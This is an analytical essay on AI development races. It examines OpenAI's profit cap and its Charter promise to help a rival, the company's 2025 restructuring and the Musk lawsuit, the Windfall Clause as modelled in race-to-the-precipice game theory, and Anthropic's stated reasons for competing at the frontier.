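TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invests $10 million. The cap takes effect only after that stake has returned $1 billion. If it returns $5 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $4 billion.

Suppose OpenAI can either release an AGI after long testing or rush it out. The careful release is certain to return $1 billion on this stake. The rushed release is equally likely to return $5 billion or to end in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Without a cap, rushing is worth $2.5 billion on average, so an investor who thinks only of money wants to rush. With the cap, rushing is worth $500 million to the investor on average, half the value of waiting. OpenAI gave much the same reason for the cap in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that it did not want an incentive "to capture value without bound" and so risk releasing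 something catastrophically dangerous.

The cap only affects very large payoffs. If the careful release returns $100 million and the rushed one has an even chance of returning $800 million, rushing has four times the expected return with or without the cap. Comparing OpenAI with an ordinary company also makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because until 2019 it had no investors seeking a return.

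In the $5 billion example, the nonprofit gets nothing from the careful release, whose profits exactly reach the cap, and an expected $2 billion from the rushed one. A board that only wanted as much money as possible for good causes would therefore rush. The cap gave OpenAI's directors no reason to care more about avoiding disaster than about the nonprofit's income, though they may well have done so. OpenAI was relying on them to have that priority without a financial incentive.

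The cap also didn't address who would direct AGI. A director with no stake who feared a Google victory had as much reason to hurry after the announcement as before. The director also had more means to hurry, since OpenAI created the company to pay for computing power and talent after deciding to grow "much faster than we'd planned". A cap of twice the investment instead of 100 times would have made any investors who still joined less greedy, but it wouldn't have changed the director's fear of Google winning.

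### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI had tried to deal with that fear a year earlier in the Charter, where it wrote that it worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. In 2019 it added that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing.

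Few companies promise to help a competitor win, but the promise makes sense if OpenAI only wants AGI to turn out well. Under the Charter, OpenAI fulfills its mission if its work helps someone else achieve it. The promise also addresses the motive that the profit cap doesn't, because it concerns who builds AGI, regardless of who profits.

OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies, because the Charter neither defines "value-aligned" nor names an outside judge. OpenAI also has to estimate how close the rival is, although the best evidence is in the rival's unpublished work. If the two laboratories are about level, whatever convinces OpenAI that the rival could succeed within two years will probably make it just as hopeful about its own chances, and it can then deny that the rival will get there first. The rival's lead is clear only when OpenAI has fallen well behind, and by then OpenAI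 gives up less by stopping and its help is less useful. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which gives it a standing reason to carry on.

Judging a rival's values is even harder for OpenAI because its founders created it out of distrust of Google. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to conclude that a rival was good enough. Google's DeepMind was an obvious candidate in 2018, since its founders had worried about safety for years. But in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, OpenAI's founders describe DeepMind as a potential dictatorship, and they never seem to have asked what would change their minds.

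In the hypothetical calculation given earlier, a developer that thought better of its rival would accept less than half as much danger in order to compete. The promise would restrain that developer, which already had less reason to race. It would not restrain a more dangerous developer that thought badly of its rival, because that developer would never judge that the rival qualified.

Anthropic has probably been the best candidate since then, because seven former OpenAI leaders founded it and it shares much of OpenAI's original concern with safety. The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI didn't break its promise, because a chatbot isn't AGI,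 but it responded to a safety-minded rival by speeding up.

Even if OpenAI were willing to stop competing, it would need an agreement with the rival it meant to help. Ehsan (2026) describes a much smaller deal in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, under which the two companies would have tested each other's models. They dropped it after it reached the contract stage. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the laboratories race mainly because they fear each other, and that each chief executive thinks he is "the safe pair of hands". This is a newsletter writer's opinion, but it would explain why nobody has volunteered to stop.

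### Whether the promise still stands

The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026. By then OpenAI also had a newer list of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) named democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and did not mention a promise to stop competing or to help a rival. In the closest passage, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to giving up its own project afterwards.

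Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This goes a little further than the text, since Altman neither repeated nor withdrew the promise. But he gave no reason for leaving it out, even though he pledged to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. OpenAI (2026) presented the five new principles as its guiding principles in its June policy agenda and was still doing so in September. OpenAI has apparently never renounced the promise, but no longer includes it when explaining what guides its work.

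Altman now gives a different answer about who should direct AGI. In a blog post from the same month, quoted by Desmarais, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". His remedy is to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. Wide access would probably spread some power, but a person who uses ChatGPT does not decide what OpenAI trains next or what its models refuse to do. Altman seems to recognise this, because he also wrote that democratic processes, and not just AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions, though he did not propose a specific process.

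### The board's power in 2023

Until the public has such a process, OpenAI's nonprofit board has the formal power to decide. OPB recounts that the board used that power in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he got his job back within days. Two directors from that time, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, have since left the board. Japan Today reports that they were among several witnesses who later testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness.

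Most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which would have left the directors in control of very little. Musk had said in 2017 that his co-founders' greatest power was their ability to leave, and in 2023 the employees used that same power to restore a chief executive against the wishes of the board that was supposed to put the mission first. Many held stakes in the company and stood to lose money if it collapsed, though loyalty to Altman and confusion about the board's reasons may have mattered as much.

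The episode is strong evidence that the directors' legal right to dismiss Altman gave them less power than it appeared to in 2019. They could not make their choice of chief executive last a week, so they would have had great trouble ordering the same employees to stop work and help a competitor. The episode doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

### How the cap ended

Investors had no votes, but they had influence because OpenAI kept needing more money. According to Mint, a group of them invested $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would convert to debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business without profit caps.

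State officials, by contrast, pushed OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is legally registered, supervise charities in their states. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it had made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. On 28 October 2025, with the agreement of both offices, OpenAI completed a restructuring that, roughly speaking, removed the cap as investors wanted but kept the nonprofit in charge.

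The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and that current and former employees and investors hold 47%. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. All shareholders now hold ordinary shares with no limit on what they can earn.

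Under these terms, the investor in the earlier example keeps all $5 billion, and a rushed release is again worth $2.5 billion on average, compared with $1 billion for a careful one. OpenAI had defended the cap as protection against this kind of gamble. In explaining the new structure, OpenAI discusses raising capital, attracting staff and tying the Foundation's resources to the company's growth, but not the gamble.

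Critics mostly objected that the nonprofit received too little for what it gave up. It had been entitled to all profits above the caps, which would have been most of the money if AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI expected. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. OpenAI answered that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Starting from the 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion, assuming it issued no new shares. The warrant may become very valuable, but it also gives the Foundation, which oversees safety, a financial reason to want extremely fast growth.

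The argument about price matters less for control, because the Foundation's power does not depend on how many shares it owns. It alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee still oversees safety for the whole organisation. But the two boards have nearly the same members. Of the Foundation's eight directors at the restructuring, seven also sat on the company's board, including Altman. To dismiss the company's directors, most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote to dismiss themselves. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, served only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI said a second director would join him within a year.

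The directors also have wide discretion because, as Mint explains, the board of a public benefit corporation decides for itself how to weigh other interests against those of shareholders. OpenAI has also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. The restructuring left a small board formally in control but removed the main limit on what investors could gain by pressing the board to hurry.

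### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's lawsuit, which challenged OpenAI's entire shift from charity to company, went to trial in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, claimed that Altman and Brockman had "stole[n] a charity" by using his early support to build a business that made them rich. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of aiding the breach. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, he wanted more than $100 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's nonprofit, and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

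Musk was asking for none of the money himself, but a win would have removed the leaders of a company that competes with his own. OpenAI said this was the point of the lawsuit. Its lawyers also argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations. They said, according to The Decoder (2026), that OpenAI had to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind. The founders had started a charity so that Google would not win, and OpenAI was now giving the same reason for moving away from that model.

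On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, and International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022. The jurors found that any harm to him had occurred before those dates. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. The Ringer (2026) quotes her saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

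The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim had been brought too late, so they never reached the question of whether anyone had breached a charitable trust. The attorneys general did not settle the matter when they accepted the restructuring, because they were negotiating over OpenAI's future structure. Musk had earlier asked the judge to intervene, arguing that OpenAI might never get their approval. She refused, as OpenAI (2026) reminded her in a court filing shortly before the trial.

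Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He cannot normally do so until the judge decides the competition claims in the same lawsuit. On 19 May he asked her for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, reported that, as of mid-October, she had not ruled on the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Court-ordered mediation and the competition claims were going ahead at the time. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported on 26 November only that he had said he would appeal. xAI went to the Ninth Circuit during the summer, but over a separate claim that OpenAI stole trade secrets. If Musk appeals and wins on the dates, a court will still have to decide whether OpenAI broke its founding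 promises.

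## The Windfall Clause and the part of the prize it cannot share

OpenAI's profit cap bound a single company and lasted less than seven years. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a paper by University of Oxford researchers, proposed a binding contract that any AI company could sign early on, promising to give away part of any extremely large profits it later earned from AI.

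### What firms would promise

The main obligations begin when a firm's annual profits pass 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had earned so much. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06%, and only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was above 0.1%.

The suggested contributions work like income tax, with a higher rate on each higher slice of profit. A firm would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the slice between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If its profits equalled 2% of gross world product, it would owe about a tenth of them. In another example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates only as an illustration.

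O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to sign before any of them has a clear prospect of such profits, while the promise is still cheap. They imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion every year for ever. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost today is about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The low expected cost also matters legally, because directors of an American company have to act in its interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court would judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, however large the eventual bill.

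The money would support people who lose their work to AI, reduce inequality and make the transition less turbulent. Signing would also be a costlier signal of good intentions than publishing a list of ethical principles. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds compensation for the centuries of human work in the training data as another reason to share AI profits. Firms might sign to please customers and attract researchers, or to make governments less likely to seize or heavily tax their profits.

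None of these aims is about making a race safer. An earlier, shorter paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), also called *The Windfall Clause*, comes closest by suggesting that sharing the money internationally could reduce hostile competition between countries for AI's benefits.

In their 2020 proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause distributes profits but leaves control of advanced AI in private hands. They call control the more complex question and set it aside. If a firm paid in shares instead of cash, they would make the shares nonvoting to avoid legal difficulties, so even a charity that owned much of the firm would have no say in what its AI did. They also write that they are not very confident anyone should adopt the clause.

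### How dislike of a rival makes a race dangerous

To judge whether the clause would make a race safer, we need to know why races are dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple explanation, using a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, which is the probability that its AI will work without a disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

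A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0, so the winner's average payoff is s. Each losing team gets (1 − e) times that, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, the developer that scored its rival's safe victory at 0.6 had an enmity of 0.4.

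Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can stay behind and collect (1 − e)s. It can also try to overtake by cutting precautions. To make up the gap, it has to lower its own safety to just under s − D, which is then roughly its payoff for winning. Overtaking is worthwhile if

s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

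The leader therefore picks s = D/e, the highest safety level at which the second team gains nothing by lowering its own safety to overtake the leader. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the race has a 75% chance of ending in disaster. The second team would get 0.05 by staying behind ((1 − 0.8) × 0.25) and the same by overtaking (0.25 − 0.2), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would get 0.1 by staying behind but 0.3 by overtaking. It would overtake, and the winning AI would be less safe than the leader had intended.

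Both teams in this example would hate a disaster and know exactly how risky their choices are. The danger comes from how much they mind losing to each other. The same lead would allow a safety level of 0.5 at an enmity of 0.4, and complete safety at 0.2 or below. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest reducing enmity by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

Having more teams also raises the risk, because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader. Suppose enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the average risk of disaster is about 83% with two teams and 92% with five. That knowledge itself increases the risk, which would be 75% if the two teams knew neither their own capability nor each other's.

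These percentages describe the model and can't be used as forecasts, partly because real developers disagree about how dangerous AGI is. The model is useful mainly because it separates the size of the lead from how much developers dislike losing, which makes it possible to judge a promise about profits by its effect on each.

### Adding the clause to the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the promise to this model. The winner gives away a share t of the prize. Firms may dislike where the money goes, and w measures how much each one does, on the same scale as enmity. A firm with w = 0 values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, while for a firm with w = 1 the donations are as bad as a disaster.

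A safe victory is now worth 1 − tw to the winner. A firm that loses to a safe rival gets less than this by (1 − t)e, because it minds the rival's victory only to the extent that the rival keeps the prize. Behaviour in the race depends on how large that loss is compared with the value of winning, so the clause replaces the enmity e with

e × (1 − t)/(1 − tw).

In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, suppose that firms don't mind the donations at all. If they pledge half the prize, they are as hostile as before, but less of the prize depends on who wins. Enmity in effect falls to 0.4, and the leader's safety doubles to 50%. A pledge of three-quarters is enough for complete safety.

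The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest would improve safety much less. Their hypothetical firm with $5 trillion in profits gives away about 10%, which in this example would raise safety from 25% to about 28%. Even a firm in the top bracket would give away less than half of its total profits. The encouraging results in Bova and colleagues' paper therefore apply to a far more generous promise than the one originally proposed.

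Firms might still make it. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm risks being the only one bound. Each firm then compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which no one has. Their standard example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. Without the clause, each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58, since it is as likely to lose as to win and the average risk of disaster is 23%. If both pledge everything, neither has a reason to hurry, disaster becomes impossible and each gets 1 − w whoever wins. Both therefore do better by signing if w is at most about 0.4.

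Firms become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous, because they have more to gain from making it safer. They will accept donations they like less if there are more competitors, if enmity is higher, or if winning depends more on taking risks and less on capability. In the most crowded races, they would sign even if they disliked the donations more than a rival's victory.

Bova and colleagues also find that firms usually wouldn't back out after learning who was ahead. A leader whose safety would otherwise be 25% gains from a suitable clause as long as w is below 0.8. It gives up part of the prize, but without the clause it would have a 75% chance of losing all of it. A leader that could already be completely safe without the clause has no such reason to sign. Other leaders might want to renegotiate for a smaller pledge, but they would prefer the original one to none.

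A harder problem is whether the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues assume it would, though they note that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that such a firm could bribe or threaten judges. Among other safeguards, they propose giving the bodies that distribute the money access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

### When part of the prize is control

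In defining the clause, Bova and colleagues write, "We assume the prize is divisible and fungible". Divisible means the winner can split the prize, and fungible means one part is as good as any other of the same size, as with dollars. They refer to the prize as profits, but say it could also be market share or economic power. Other race models treat the prize similarly. In the model used in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), developers who finish at the same time share the benefit.

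The Windfall Clause is a reasonable way to treat money, but a developer may also be racing to control an AI system's values. Musk, for instance, would have had the same quarrel with Larry Page even if Google had promised all its profits to charity.

The following extension of the two models was made for this discussion and does not appear in either paper. Let a share m of the prize be money, and let the rest, v = 1 − m, be control over the system's values. A firm's enmity can differ between the two parts, so let eₘ be how much it minds a rival getting the money and eᵥ be how much it minds a rival choosing the values. The clause gives away a share t of the money and leaves control with the winner.

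A safe victory is then worth m(1 − tw) + v. Losing to a safe rival costs a firm m(1 − t)eₘ + v·eᵥ compared with winning safely. Dividing this cost by the value of a safe victory gives the effective enmity, the number that sets the leader's safety:

[m(1 − t)eₘ + v·eᵥ] / [m(1 − tw) + v]

If the prize is all money, this formula reduces to the one from Bova and colleagues. If it is all control, the formula gives eᵥ, which does not depend on t, so the amount the firms pledge makes no difference.

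The table gives the leader's safety when its lead is 0.2, both enmities are 0.8 and nobody minds the donations.

| Make-up of the prize | No clause | Half the money pledged | All the money pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All money | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Three-quarters money | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| Half money | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| One-quarter money | 25% | 29% | 33% |
| All control over values | 25% | 25% | 25% |

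Without the clause, the five races are equally dangerous, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by how recklessly the firms behaved. With all the money pledged, the race for money is completely safe, while the race for control still has a 75% chance of disaster. When the prize is half money, a full pledge raises safety to 50%, and the firms have no more money to offer. Safety is then D/(v × eᵥ), which can rise only if the lead grows, less is at stake in the choice of values, or rivals fear each other's values less.

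The clause also becomes harder to agree on. If the prize is all money, the leader in the table gains from a suitable clause if its dislike of the donations is below 0.8. If half the prize is control, the limit falls to about 0.59, because the donations now bring the leader less safety.

Pledging money to causes the firms dislike can even make the race more dangerous. Suppose half the prize is money, and the firms mind losing the money only a little (eₘ = 0.2) but care a great deal about who chooses the values (eᵥ = 0.8). Without the clause, effective enmity is 0.5 and safety is 40%. If the firms pledge all the money and don't mind where it goes, safety rises to 50%. But if their dislike of the causes is 0.6, effective enmity rises to about 0.57 and safety falls to 35%.

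This happens because a firm that expects less from a safe victory has less to lose in a disaster. In the example, the disliked donations cut the value of a safe victory from 1 to 0.7. The firm still fears its rival's values as much as before, but it now has less reason to be careful. If the prize is all money, the clause can't backfire this way, because every dollar it sends to a bad cause is also a dollar the rival doesn't get.

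The choice of causes is therefore part of the safety problem, and the likely choices would not please everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that firms could have some influence over the spending, which would make signing more attractive. They also suggest electing some of the people in charge by popular vote, or giving international organisations a role. A developer that mainly fears government control of AI might strongly dislike a fund that governments help to run, and another might feel the same about a fund that its rivals influence.

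Nobody has measured m for a real developer, and it probably differs between people in the same company. Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 email to Musk suggests both parts of the prize mattered to them. The middle rows of the table are a better guess than the extremes, and in those rows a full pledge helps but doesn't make the race safe.

### Private and public prizes in civil war

Economists who study civil war make a similar distinction between prizes. Esteban and Ray's *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* models groups that spend resources fighting one another. The winners divide a private prize, such as oil revenue, among themselves, while a public prize, such as political power or the dominance of a religion, benefits every member of the winning group at once. The prize is public only within that group, though the losers also have to live with the outcome.

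A group that loses a private prize goes without it, and it matters little which rival won, but when the prize is public, who wins can matter a great deal to the losers. For example, a religious minority might live comfortably under one neighbouring group and face persecution under another. In the race model, eᵥ represents the same kind of loss.

The theory uses this difference, along with two measures of division, to help predict which divided countries will fight most. Fractionalization is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. Polarization is highest when a country has two large groups that are far apart. In the simplest version, which treats all groups as equally far apart, fractionalization is the sum of n(1 − n) over all groups and polarization is the sum of n²(1 − n), where n is each group's share of the population. A country with two equal groups has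 a fractionalization of 0.5 and a polarization of 0.25. With ten equal groups, fractionalization rises to 0.9 and polarization falls to 0.09.

In Esteban and Ray's model, the level of conflict is approximately a weighted average of these two measures and a third related to the Gini index of inequality. The weights depend partly on how public the prize is. A more public prize gives polarization more weight, because a large group then faces another large group whose rule it would hate.

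Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, tested the theory by comparing countries' ethnic divisions with the conflict they had experienced. In a working paper for the same project, Esteban and colleagues say they computed the measures from James Fearon's dataset of ethnic groups and from *Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages. They estimated how far apart two groups were from the distance between their languages, so groups that speak related languages count as less divided than groups that speak unrelated ones.

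All three measures were significantly correlated with conflict. The pattern persisted when the economists also accounted for the cohesion of each country's groups and the importance of public goods there, combining the variables as the theory prescribes. In a review of this research, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray conclude that polarization influences conflict more when the prize is public, and fractionalization more when it is private.

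The added information on public goods makes this a better test of the theory. In a draft from the previous year, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2011) used the theory to infer from the correlations how important public goods were in conflict. That inference can't count as evidence for the theory, because it assumes the theory.

Mayoral and Ray (2021) later compared individual groups as well as types of prize. Oil money provides more per person in a small group, while political power is not used up when more members enjoy it. The theory therefore predicts that small groups will fight over private prizes and large groups over public ones. *Polarization and Conflict*, a summary of the research, reports significant support for this prediction in a global dataset of ethnic groups. This adds useful evidence by testing the same distinction through group size instead of a country's overall divisions.

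If the theory is right, sharing oil revenue should do more to calm a conflict over oil than a conflict over which religion the state will favour. For the same reason, the Windfall Clause should do less to calm a race over values than a race over money. But the studies find correlations between division and war, which don't show that a payment would have prevented any particular war. Language is also a rough guide to what people want from a government, since groups with similar languages can have bitter religious disputes.

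The comparison with AI developers is even looser. An ethnic group may have millions of members, most of whom cannot simply join the other side, whereas researchers often move between AI companies. The civil-war data also measure fighting, while the race model is about carelessness. Still, the data give some independent support to the idea that people compete differently over prizes the winners can divide than over prizes everyone has to live with.

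### Whether profit rules can starve a race over values

Civil wars also show why money and control may be hard to separate. A group that captures the state gets its oil revenue, which it can use to stay in power. If AI profits buy control in the same way, a rule about profits may also weaken a contest over values.

The Windfall Clause could limit the winner's control after the race by leaving the winner with less to spend. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that extreme wealth could give the shareholders of a few AI firms disproportionate political and cultural power, possibly for a long time. If a winner would use its profits to gain such control, the money part of the prize is larger than it looks. Suppose the prize seems to be half money and half control, but half of the control would come from spending the profits. The prize is then three-quarters money, and in the table a full pledge raises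 safety to 100% instead of 50%.

That large difference could make the clause much more valuable than the half-money row suggests. But the winner doesn't need windfall profits to decide what its system will refuse to do or whose instructions it will follow. It can decide both during development, before the finished system has earned anything. Profits might help it spread the system or lobby against regulation, so the clause could limit how far the winner's values reach without changing them.

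Profit rules could also affect a race before anyone wins. Even an idealistic developer needs a lot of capital, as OpenAI's founders learned in 2017, and many investors want a return. If a rule limits their return, they may invest elsewhere, and some developers who wanted to race over values won't be able to afford it.

The race model gives this argument some support. If capabilities are spread evenly over the same range, the average gap between the top two teams is twice as large with two teams as with five. A rule that kept three of the five out would therefore let the leader be safer, even if the remaining teams disliked each other as much as before. A shortage of capital might also slow everyone down and leave more time for safety research, a benefit the model doesn't include.

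But the effect depends on who runs short of money. If the leader signs and its rival doesn't, investors may move to the rival. In the original example, a fall in the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would cut the leader's safety from 25% to 12.5%. The same would happen if a shortage halved every team's capability, because the gaps between them would halve too. In this model, scarce capital makes the race safer when it removes competitors rather than narrowing the gaps between them.

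O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously the risk that signing the clause would put off investors. They would let a firm meet its obligation in shares and raise new money by selling other shares with a prior claim on the windfall. New investors would then have less reason to prefer a firm that hadn't signed. This would probably make the clause easier to accept, but it would also remove much of the pressure that might have limited funding for the race.

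The clause's low expected cost causes the same difficulty. A promise expected to cost a firm about $650 million is unlikely to discourage people investing many billions. A much stricter promise might discourage them, but firms would be less willing to sign it and more eager to escape it later, as OpenAI escaped its cap.

Some developers need little outside investment. Google can pay for AI research from its other businesses, and governments can use taxes. If a profit rule cut off funding only to developers that depended on investors, it might leave the race to Google and governments. A government racing for security or ideology has even less reason than a company to stop because someone has promised to share the profits.

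## Anthropic's case for competing at the frontier

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that several of them had shown in 2019 that AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic called arguably the first modern large language model. Their part in these advances led the founders to expect very rapid progress in AI.

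Anthropic's founders wrote that AI's impact might rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and that they weren't confident it would go well. That explains why they wanted to work on safety, but not why they left OpenAI, which had made the same case. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that he had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when he could leave with people he trusted and pursue his own. People often describe leaving an employer politely, so his account may be incomplete. But even by that account, a disagreement about how to make AI safe added another company to the race, much as distrust of Google had led to OpenAI's founding in 2015.

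### Why safety research needed large models

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it existed largely because it believed safety researchers had to work on frontier systems. Some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only with a capable model. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right, which is little use if they argue badly. Researchers would also have to learn how well each method works as models grow. And if large models turned out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could provide convincing evidence of it.

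Anthropic didn't want its research to speed up dangerous technology, but it also didn't want "excessive caution" to leave the most careful researchers with systems far behind the frontier. It thought papers alone weren't enough, and that an organisation had to know how to build the latest safety research into real products quickly.

Anthropic's potential contribution depended on how hard safety turned out to be. If existing methods were nearly sufficient, a catastrophe was unlikely whatever Anthropic did. If catastrophe was possible but enough research could prevent it, the company might make a large difference, and it designed its research mainly for this case. If safety was essentially unsolvable, its role would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. In a slightly less bleak case, the response might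 be to halt AI progress while research caught up. Because signs of these bad cases might be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic said it should always act as though it might be in one until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

None of this requires Anthropic to win. A company a few months behind the leader could study nearly the same dangers, and its warnings would carry weight because they would go against its commercial interests. A developer that wants to choose AGI's values can't settle for a close second, because it could then have no say in what those values are.

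But a company can do harm just by staying close behind the leader. In the race model described earlier, a newcomer that halves the leader's lead also halves the leader's safety, even if the newcomer never overtakes. The model assumes that the second team would overtake if it could gain from it. A follower that had credibly promised not to overtake would put less pressure on the leader. Anthropic's case for competing therefore depended a good deal on whether others could trust it to stay behind.

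### From holding Claude back to leading

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude in 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By its own account, it gave up the chance to release an unusually capable model early. This is the best evidence that the founders meant what they wrote, although a small company may also have lacked the staff and computing power to release a product.

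Anthropic's restraint may have done little to slow the race. OpenAI reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT after learning that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Rivals react to what they think a company is about to do, so privately holding a model back doesn't necessarily reassure them.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic promised about later models. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen described a similar conversation in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only the second-best and wait for someone else to raise the standard. Some employees have since said that this was never an explicit commitment and was at most what the company was trying to do at the time. No published document settles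 the question, but two people separately remember much the same assurance, so it's hard to explain it all as one person's misunderstanding.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than competing models. By November 2026 Amodei was crediting his staff with building "the most capable AI systems", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Whatever he had promised, the company no longer followed the policy that Moskovitz and Branwen remembered.

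Anthropic's stated reasoning also changed. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes, with some scorn, the passage on Anthropic's "calculated bet", in which the company says it doesn't want to "cede that ground" to less careful developers. In 2023 Anthropic said it needed to be at the frontier mostly to do research. In the later passage it also wants to occupy the frontier so that others don't, which requires being in the lead. Anthropic still refers readers to the 2023 statement as if the argument were the same.

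Amodei also argues for competing as part of a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and competitors copy them to keep their customers, recruits and reputation. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes him as saying that the aim is to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". The plan still gives Anthropic a reason to stay near the front indefinitely, because competitors won't copy a company that doesn't matter.

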